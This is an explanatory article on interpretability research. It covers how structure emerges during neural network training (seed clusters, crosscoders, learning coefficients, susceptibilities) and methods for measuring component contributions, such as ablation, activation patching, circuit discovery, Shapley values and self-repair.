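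However, a continuous measure does not remove every jump. In the deep linear network with two patterns, the loss itself fell abruptly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis, improvement still looked abrupt on about 8 per cent of the most sharply improving tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

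### Success and failure across seeds

Plots of ability against size usually show a single training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues instead used 200 seeds per size when they trained small transformers to add numbers. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, runs that could handle the longer sums and runs that could not.

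Such clusters can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 80 per cent and failed runs score zero, and that the chance of success is 20, 40 and 60 per cent at three successive model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 16 to 32 to 48 per cent, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could easily see scores of 0, 0 and 80. In the addition experiments, the average also rose more evenly than the most common score.

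The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, the largest loss on any token of an answer, averaged over all answers. They also found clusters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They took a pretrained model with half a billion weights, randomised its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some still scored near zero, but others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. When questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data, every copy scored about 25 per cent or higher. The loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters, but the ordinary training loss did not.

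The MMLU jump therefore reflects learning the answer format more than gaining knowledge, and the 80 copies shared most of their starting weights. The addition networks, trained from scratch, are better evidence that runs can end in distinct states. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Adding layers made success possible but did not guarantee it, because the seed still determined which runs acquired the ability. The two clusters appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. But all these results describe finished models, so they do not show how quickly any run reached its final state.

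### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Within a single run, abrupt changes can disappear from the loss because it averages over so many predictions. Michaud and colleagues built an explanation of scaling laws on this idea. Scaling laws are the smooth curves that relate loss to model size, data or training time. Their quantisation model supposes that a network learns separate skills, or quanta, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose that predictions require the $k$-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that a missing skill adds the same loss whenever a prediction requires it. The avoidable loss that remains after the network has learned $n$ skills is then

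$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network with every skill. If $\alpha = 1$, the first ten skills remove 94 per cent of the avoidable loss. The hundredth accounts for only 0.006 per cent, so nobody would notice it in the total even if the network learned it in a single step. But gradual learning would also produce a smooth curve. To tell the two apart, researchers have to take the total apart.

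One way is to follow the loss on individual tokens, but a single token may depend on several skills that the network learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divide the loss by example and also by direction in the space of weights. If $b$ is a direction of unit length, movement along $b$ between two checkpoints changes the loss on example $x$ by approximately

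$$\Delta_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of that example's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance the weights moved in that direction. The full method also corrects for curvature. The team used the directions in which the total loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They then added up the changes over training and grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

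The team tested this on a three-layer transformer learning to add two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry from the previous column. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by carrying, since no group had more than 51 per cent of cases with a carry. When the team also divided the loss by direction, 97 per cent of the cases in one group had a carry. About 36 per cent of these direction-based groups had their main change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

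Kangaslahti and colleagues used the same method to find grammatical patterns in a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that could be described simply by parts of speech. One group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way.

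The carrying result is good evidence that a loss curve can hide a distinct skill, but weaker evidence that the model learned the skill suddenly. The team dated each change by the moment of greatest acceleration, and even a slowly changing curve has such a moment. They also excluded tokens whose loss rose along a direction, on average nearly half of the tokens in the addition task. The best choice of directions remains an open question.

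### Progress measures

Examples whose losses fall together may depend on the same skill, but the loss curves do not show what the network computes. Researchers who already know which structure to expect can define a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that tracks the structure as it forms. In networks trained on modular addition, such measures change long before test accuracy does.

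*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) applied this approach to sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a model must work out how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. Earlier research had found that small transformers encode these probabilities in their last layer. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers for 10 million steps and repeatedly fitted a linear probe, a linear formula that estimates the probabilities from the network's activations. The probe's error and the prediction loss soon began to fall smoothly, both roughly following power laws, so in this case an internal structure formed without a visible jump.

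Between 10 million and 100 million steps of a longer run, the probe's error stopped falling, began to rise, and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size cannot represent the exact probabilities, so it may pass close to them on its way to a slightly different representation. A progress measure defined as distance from an ideal may therefore get worse even though nothing has gone wrong in training. Farrugia-Roberts claims only that the representation and the predictions improved together, not that one improvement caused the other.

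### Tracking features with crosscoders

A progress measure can only find a structure that its designers have defined in advance. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this restriction by using a crosscoder, a separate network that learns a common dictionary of features for many checkpoints. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, ideally one that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. The crosscoder reconstructs the activations $a^\theta(x)$ of checkpoint $\theta$ on input $x$ as

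$$\hat{a}^\theta(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^\theta + b^\theta$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that input, $d_i^\theta$ its direction at that checkpoint and $b^\theta$ a constant. All checkpoints share the same strengths, but each has its own directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with $f_i(x)\,\|d_i^\theta\|$, which encourages the crosscoder to use only a few features at a time. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, a long direction there would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length of $d_i^\theta$ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

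Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia language models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion, using 32 of each model's 154 public checkpoints. Some features, mostly tied to particular tokens, were already present in the random starting weights. They weakened sharply around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000. At about that time, most features also rotated by nearly 90 degrees. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and most then persisted through over 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

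In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, and features that depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 features from their strongest examples, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explains little of the variation in timing.

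Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and later ones are 1,000 steps apart, which limits how precisely anyone can date a feature's appearance. If a direction in the network gradually came to respond to different inputs, the crosscoder would have to describe this as one feature fading while another grew, because it uses the same feature strengths at every checkpoint.

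### The volume of low-loss weights

The local learning coefficient describes how tightly the data constrains a network's weights, without identifying any features. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at a minimum. In the simplest case,

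$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. In general, the formula also has a logarithmic factor.

If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = \tfrac14$. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the area 10,000-fold in the first example but only tenfold in the second. For the deep linear network with a single pattern, the loss $\tfrac12(s-cd)^2$ is zero along a curve of weights, so the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = \tfrac12$ even though the network has two weights. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate solution, whose weights can change more freely without changing the function.

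Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator instead takes random samples $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, from a distribution that favours low loss:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right), \qquad \hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. In practice, the samples come from gradient steps with added noise. The estimator works because each direction's contribution to the average depends on how the loss rises along it. If the pull of $\gamma$ is weak, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes $\tfrac12$, however steep it is, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes $\tfrac14$, and a completely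 flat one contributes nothing.

Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower coefficients in an image classifier, along with better test accuracy. Most of the runs had reached nearly the same training loss, so the loss did not show this effect of the training procedure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes another way to estimate local volume, which needs only a few samples. It replaces the loss with the change in the network's predictions, so it works far from a minimum.

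### Single heads and subsets of the data

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the coefficient in two ways. One version varies only one attention head's weights, to measure how tightly the data constrains that head. The other calculates the loss on only part of the data, to measure how tightly that part constrains the weights. The paper applies both versions throughout the training of a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks.

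The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then separated. When the team grouped the curves automatically, the groups matched the functions it had independently identified for the heads. Heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low coefficients. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams, short token sequences that may have gaps, tended to have higher coefficients.

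Two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head, replacing its output with an uninformative value, and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code.

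The coefficients also led the team to a circuit that nobody had described before. They used text generated by a one-layer transformer to measure how much information each head held about simple multigrams. Partway through training, the first-layer multigram heads' coefficients on this text began to fall relative to those on the full data. The team suspected that these heads were storing fewer simple patterns so that they could pass information to the second layer. Ablations at different checkpoints supported this. Late in training, a bracket-matching head in the second layer needed input from the first-layer heads to handle nested brackets, but by the end it hardly needed them for brackets without nesting.

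Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the coefficients more than their exact values, because nobody knows the true values for transformers and a network in training is probably not at a minimum. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the approach in a larger model, Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used ablations and other interventions to find the 26 attention heads and feed-forward blocks that the model uses to close nested brackets. They then compared the local geometry of all 144 components with the effect of removing each one.

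With standard settings, the noisy sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the trained solution. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that preserved the predictions. At the final checkpoint, the estimated coefficients ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. A related count of tightly constrained directions hardly followed the circuit's growth during training. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.09 with changes in the ablation effects. Once a component has formed, it can become more influential without more of its directions becoming constrained.

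### Susceptibilities

Later work measures which individual predictions a component is involved in. The susceptibility of component $C$ to token $y$ after context $x$ estimates how the component would respond if that combination became slightly more common in the data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define it as

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\!\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

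where $\phi_C$ is a quantity measured on the component, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. The covariance is taken over weights sampled near the trained ones, as for the learning coefficient. Each token therefore has a list of numbers, one per component, and tokens with similar lists probably depend on the network in similar ways.

Gordon and colleagues calculated these lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. One cluster contained words that start sentences, and another contained the exponent 2 in formulas. Half the clusters matched features from a sparse autoencoder (the single-checkpoint counterpart of a crosscoder) trained on a model five times as large. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are probably not quirks of one small network.

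The method can also track changes during training. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on a transformer with 3 million weights, in which susceptibilities linked repeated sequences in the data to the induction circuit. The susceptibilities for these sequences were small at first and grew quickly as the model developed. The explanation for the clusters is less certain. Gordon and colleagues propose that each cluster reflects a dominant statistical pattern in the data, but nobody can compute these patterns directly for real text.

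### From Bayesian theory to gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrives. With $n$ examples, the learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

so it weighs accuracy against complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy by about 84, which makes it $e^{84}$ times as probable. With 30,000, the complex solution is ahead by about 94. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples, and it switches sharply although neither solution has changed.

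Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, conjectured that most abrupt transitions in training are transitions of this Bayesian kind. The two are not obviously the same, because a Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once as the data grows, while gradient descent follows a single path over time. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the shape of the loss determines both, and report checking the relationship by hand in one toy model. In a later review of the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy named the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent as one of the theory's missing pieces.

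*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test, using a single attention head that must output the token before each position, the first step of an induction circuit. The theory describes the head's behaviour with two numbers, one for how evenly it attends to the whole sequence and one for how strongly it attends to the previous token.

A softmax head averages over the whole sequence until it has enough training examples, and then switches to copying. In the theory, the two solutions coexist, and the head switches when copying becomes more probable. For the sequences in the experiment, this happened at about 300 examples, with a sudden drop in loss. Linear attention also learned to average first, but then moved gradually towards copying. The choice of attention function thus determined whether the structure appeared abruptly.

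Networks trained with Adam closely matched these predictions, which supports using the Bayesian theory for ordinary training. But Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of data and examined trained networks, so they tested where training ends rather than when a structure appears during a run. For linear attention, they reported only the runs that reached the best solution, because some others got stuck elsewhere. During training, the weights did not follow the slope of the theory's simplified landscape.

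Lavie and colleagues conclude that, as the amount of data grows, nothing in the head's behaviour signals softmax copying before it appears. Their formula predicts the critical amount of data in advance, but deriving the formula required knowing both the task and the structure to expect.

It is also unclear whether abrupt transitions account for most of a network's structure. Hoogland and colleagues recognised that their programme could fail if most structures form gradually, or if transitions are so frequent that nobody can tell which ones matter. Some of the crosscoder features formed abruptly and others gradually, and the hidden-state probabilities in Farrugia-Roberts's networks improved smoothly.

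### Changes that happen together

Ji and colleagues' results show that two measures can misleadingly appear linked because they change at the same time. They measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each component's weights, and compared changes in this sensitivity with changes in the effect of removing the component. The median correlation across components was 0.51. When they replaced each component's removal effect with the median effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the apparent link came from a trend that the whole model shared.

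Most of these methods also work in retrospect. Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on early and late checkpoints together, and Kangaslahti and colleagues needed whole training histories to group their examples. Wang and colleagues could not confidently sort attention heads without seeing how their coefficients developed. The learning coefficient may sometimes detect changes earlier. Daniel Murfet, one of Hoogland's co-authors, reported that in the toy model it seemed to register a transition before the loss did.

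Even an early signal would not identify a cause. Previous-token features appeared before induction features in Pythia, which could mean that induction depends on them, or that the two formed independently and induction took longer to learn. To separate these explanations, researchers have to interfere with training, for example by preventing the previous-token structure from forming, or patch attention from one checkpoint into another.

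## Measuring what each part of a trained network contributes

Interfering with a finished network is much easier than interfering with its training. A researcher can switch off one attention head, run the same prompt again and compare the outputs.

Many such experiments study one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers usually measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score a model gives to a token before softmax turns the scores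 into probabilities.

### Removing a component

To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its output while the network runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt.

The choice of replacement value matters because later layers may depend on a signal that a component sends whatever the prompt, and setting the component to zero removes that signal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin of the correct answer over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the same 12 neurons' values with their values from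 other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on the constant signal, and nothing suggested that these neurons carried information about a particular city.

Mean ablation keeps such a constant signal, but the average may be a value that no actual prompt produces. Resample ablation uses a value from another actual prompt, but the result is noisier because it depends on which prompt is chosen.

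### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching makes the choice of the other prompt deliberate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that recalls where landmarks are. The experiment needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves those activations too.
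3. In the patched run, the model reads one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the other.

If $m$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", a common score for a patch that puts a clean value into the corrupted run is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch. The score is then 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the difference.

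A patch can detect only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a location, so components that handle English or locations in general behave alike in the two runs and score zero. To find where the model represents the prompt's language, Heimersheim and Nanda would instead patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested several measures and methods of corruption, and found that both choices could change which parts appeared important. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's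 logit, so they recommend looking at the two logits separately as well.

### Restoring and corrupting are different tests

In denoising, researchers put a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, they put its corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The results can differ greatly because the rest of the run is corrupted in denoising and clean in noising.

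Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so corruption identifies both as necessary. Restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize", because the corrupted prompt still lacks the word "Peace". Restoring only the neuron does, even though the circuit needs the head, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's contribution.

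Path patching gives finer detail by changing only what one component receives from another. Ordinary patching can fail to distinguish a head that affects the output through a later neuron from one that affects it directly while the neuron boosts its signal. Path patching distinguishes them because changing the direct path from the head to the output has an effect only in the second case.

### Estimating patches from gradients

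Patching every component separately requires a run for each one, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the output measure. If a component's activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m(a)$$

The first factor is the change in activation, and the second is the slope of the measure at the starting point. Two forward runs supply all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, supplies all the slopes.

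The estimate is exact if the measure depends linearly on the activation between the two values, but it can be badly wrong if the measure has levelled off. Suppose the measure is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and a patch changes $a$ from 6 to −2. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the estimated drop is 0.02, but the real drop is 0.88. Softmax attention flattens in the same way when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Yavuz therefore used gradients only to shortlist neurons, then measured the strongest candidates with real interventions.

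### Searching for circuits automatically

Automated circuit discovery treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A connection means that one component's output is part of another's input, through the residual stream. The best-known method, ACDC, tests the connections one at a time by replacing the signal each one carries with its value from a corrupted run. If the output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection and continues with the smaller graph. Other methods rank all the connections by gradient-based estimates of their effect on the output, or learn a mask that switches connections on and off while keeping the output close to the original.

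When either of two connections is enough to produce a behavior, ACDC keeps only one of them. It removes the first one it tests, because deleting it changes nothing, and keeps the second, which is now indispensable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that the search order decides which one is kept. With learned masks, the outcome depends on the mask's starting values. Gradient estimates tend to miss both connections, since neither matters while the other is intact.

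Chen and colleagues therefore ran each search in both directions, corrupting the clean run and restoring the corrupted one. If only corruption reveals a group of connections, the receiving component probably needs all of them. If only restoration reveals them, any one is probably enough. Connections that both searches find should contribute separately. The team checked these labels on the name task by deleting one or two connections from each kind of group. Deleting a second connection added little damage where all were needed, and deleting just one did little damage where any one was enough. Where connections contributed separately, deleting two did much more damage than deleting one.

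Searching in both directions also made circuits more reproducible. For ACDC circuits with 1,000 connections, two runs with different seeds disagreed on about 22 more connections when the search used only corruption than when it used both directions. But the proportions of the three kinds varied with the search method, so they reflect the method as much as GPT-2.

A reported circuit also depends on how researchers evaluate it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying sequences in Pythia models. Many evaluations keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, even those the search rejected. This inflated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

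### Graphs of learned features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to interpret. Attribution graphs, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, use learned features instead. The researchers train transcoders, networks that receive the same input as a feed-forward block and approximate its output with only a few features active at a time. They then build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the feed-forward blocks. For a single prompt, they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run, so that each active feature has a linear effect on the input of later features. They can therefore calculate the strength of each connection by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight of its path to the later feature.

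Transcoders do not exactly reproduce the blocks they replace, so the graph includes error terms that make the sums correct but have no interpretation. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the name task, it would therefore omit a central step, in which some heads steer attention away from the repeated name. A transcoder may also compute the same output differently from the original block, since its training rewards only matching that output.

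For these reasons, researchers test the graph's predictions by intervening in the original model. Yavuz describes an example from the interpretability company Goodfire. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when Goodfire removed 18 neurons identified with an attribution graph, it answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with those neurons removed and 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead. The group clearly mattered to the answer, but the experiment did not measure how much each neuron contributed or show whether each neuron has a well-defined contribution.

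### Two parts and one effect

The difficulty arises even with two parts, A and B. If the behaviour has the value 1 when both are working and 0 when neither is, both parts may be needed, either may be enough alone, or each may add half.

| | Both needed | Either enough | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value with B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
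| Gain from restoring A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a behaviour needs two parts, removing either one destroys it, so each seems wholly responsible and the losses add up to 200 per cent. If either part is enough, removing one changes nothing and the losses add up to zero, although removing both would end the behaviour. Removing both parts and then restoring one at a time reverses these totals, with gains of zero in the first case and 200 per cent in the second.

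Shapley values, which come from game theory, always give shares that add up to the whole. They average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If $v(S)$ is the value when only the parts in set $S$ are working, A's share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12\,[v(AB) - v(B)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from restoring A alone and the second is the loss from removing A. With two parts, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the two patching tests. Their difference is the interaction,

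$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

which reveals how the parts work together, and the averaging discards it. All three columns of the table end in one half, although an engineer who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to remove one part in the first case and two in the second. With more parts, the same average runs over many more orders. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to individual neurons in 2020, in a method called Neuron Shapley.

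Biologists and philosophers faced this problem long before it came up for neural networks. Lewontin argued in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) that it often makes no sense to ask how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting bricks, but we can't do this if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin also stressed that a statistical split of the variation in a population depends on which genes and environments that population contains. Patching has the same limitation, since its results depend on the prompts.

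Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) distinguishes how much each cause contributed from which cause made a difference. When gravity and an electric force act on the same particle, each contributes the acceleration it would produce alone. A plant's height can't be divided this way between genes and environment, because neither produces any height without the other, but we can still compare plants with different genes in the same soil. Ablation and patching make this kind of comparison between versions of a network. The result measures a part's share of the network's behavior only if the parts contribute separately.

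### Interactions in a real circuit

When a researcher patches a single head, the rest of the network plays the role of the second part. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus exactly this interaction. They also show where the interaction comes from. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in the signals that bypass it, then

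$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the measure with respect to the residual stream. The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it is small if the two prompts are nearly alike.

This explains why researchers who used very similar prompts rarely noticed a problem. In GPT-2 small, the two tests ranked heads almost identically on a grammar task where one word changed between singular and plural, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it contained three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. Networks compiled directly from short programs are a common benchmark for circuit discovery, but the team found no interactions in 99 of 129 of them, so a method can do well on this benchmark and still fail on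 a trained model.

Restoring and corrupting the same head can give very different results. In GPT-2 small, restoring one name mover head raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The interaction was therefore −2.28, close to the "either enough" case. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone did almost nothing, because the other parts of the circuit were still corrupted, but corrupting one in the intact model caused clear damage.

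Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been ablated. These heads help the model in one setting and push it towards the wrong name in the other, so a single figure for their contribution would be misleading.

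### Self-repair

When part of a network is removed, other parts sometimes appear to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and late feed-forward blocks that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The effect appeared even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout had earlier been proposed as the cause of such compensation.

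Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit of the correct token through the residual stream, with later components held fixed. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later components. If an attention head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later layers have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used this definition to test individual heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

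Part of the self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier signal. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the neuron has not taken over the head's function.

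Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing counterweights explain self-repair in general. They studied four language models, each with between 7 and 9 billion weights, that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing this core signal, they turned it down gradually, on a scale where $\lambda = 1$ is its normal strength, 0 is neutral and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay level and then jump. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

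$$E(\lambda) = E_{\text{own}} + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, typically to within 9 per cent of a component's range.

The scale also shows why ablation methods disagree. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 5 and each unit of $\lambda$ changes the activation by 1. Zero ablation on the true statement then sets $\lambda$ to −5, far beyond the value for the false statement. On the false statement, where the scale runs the other way, it sets $\lambda$ to +5 and exaggerates the existing signal. In both cases, the experimenter inserts a strong signal for "false" while intending to remove information.

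The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in this task, but the explanation may not apply more widely. Ahmad and colleagues examined a single task and chose components whose weights already linked them to words for truth or falsity. On the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights.

Why training produces self-repair is unknown. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally damage components, so that networks with some redundancy learn better. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each successive layer tends to reduce whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later head makes up for what an earlier one fails to do. Neither team tested its idea by changing the training.

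### Removing parts together and keeping only some

Single ablations cannot reveal a part that matters only after another has failed. Suppose a network uses part B only when part A is missing. While A works, removing B changes nothing and the gradient for B is zero, just as for a part with no function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based on such measurements of the intact network can always distinguish a backup part from one with no function.

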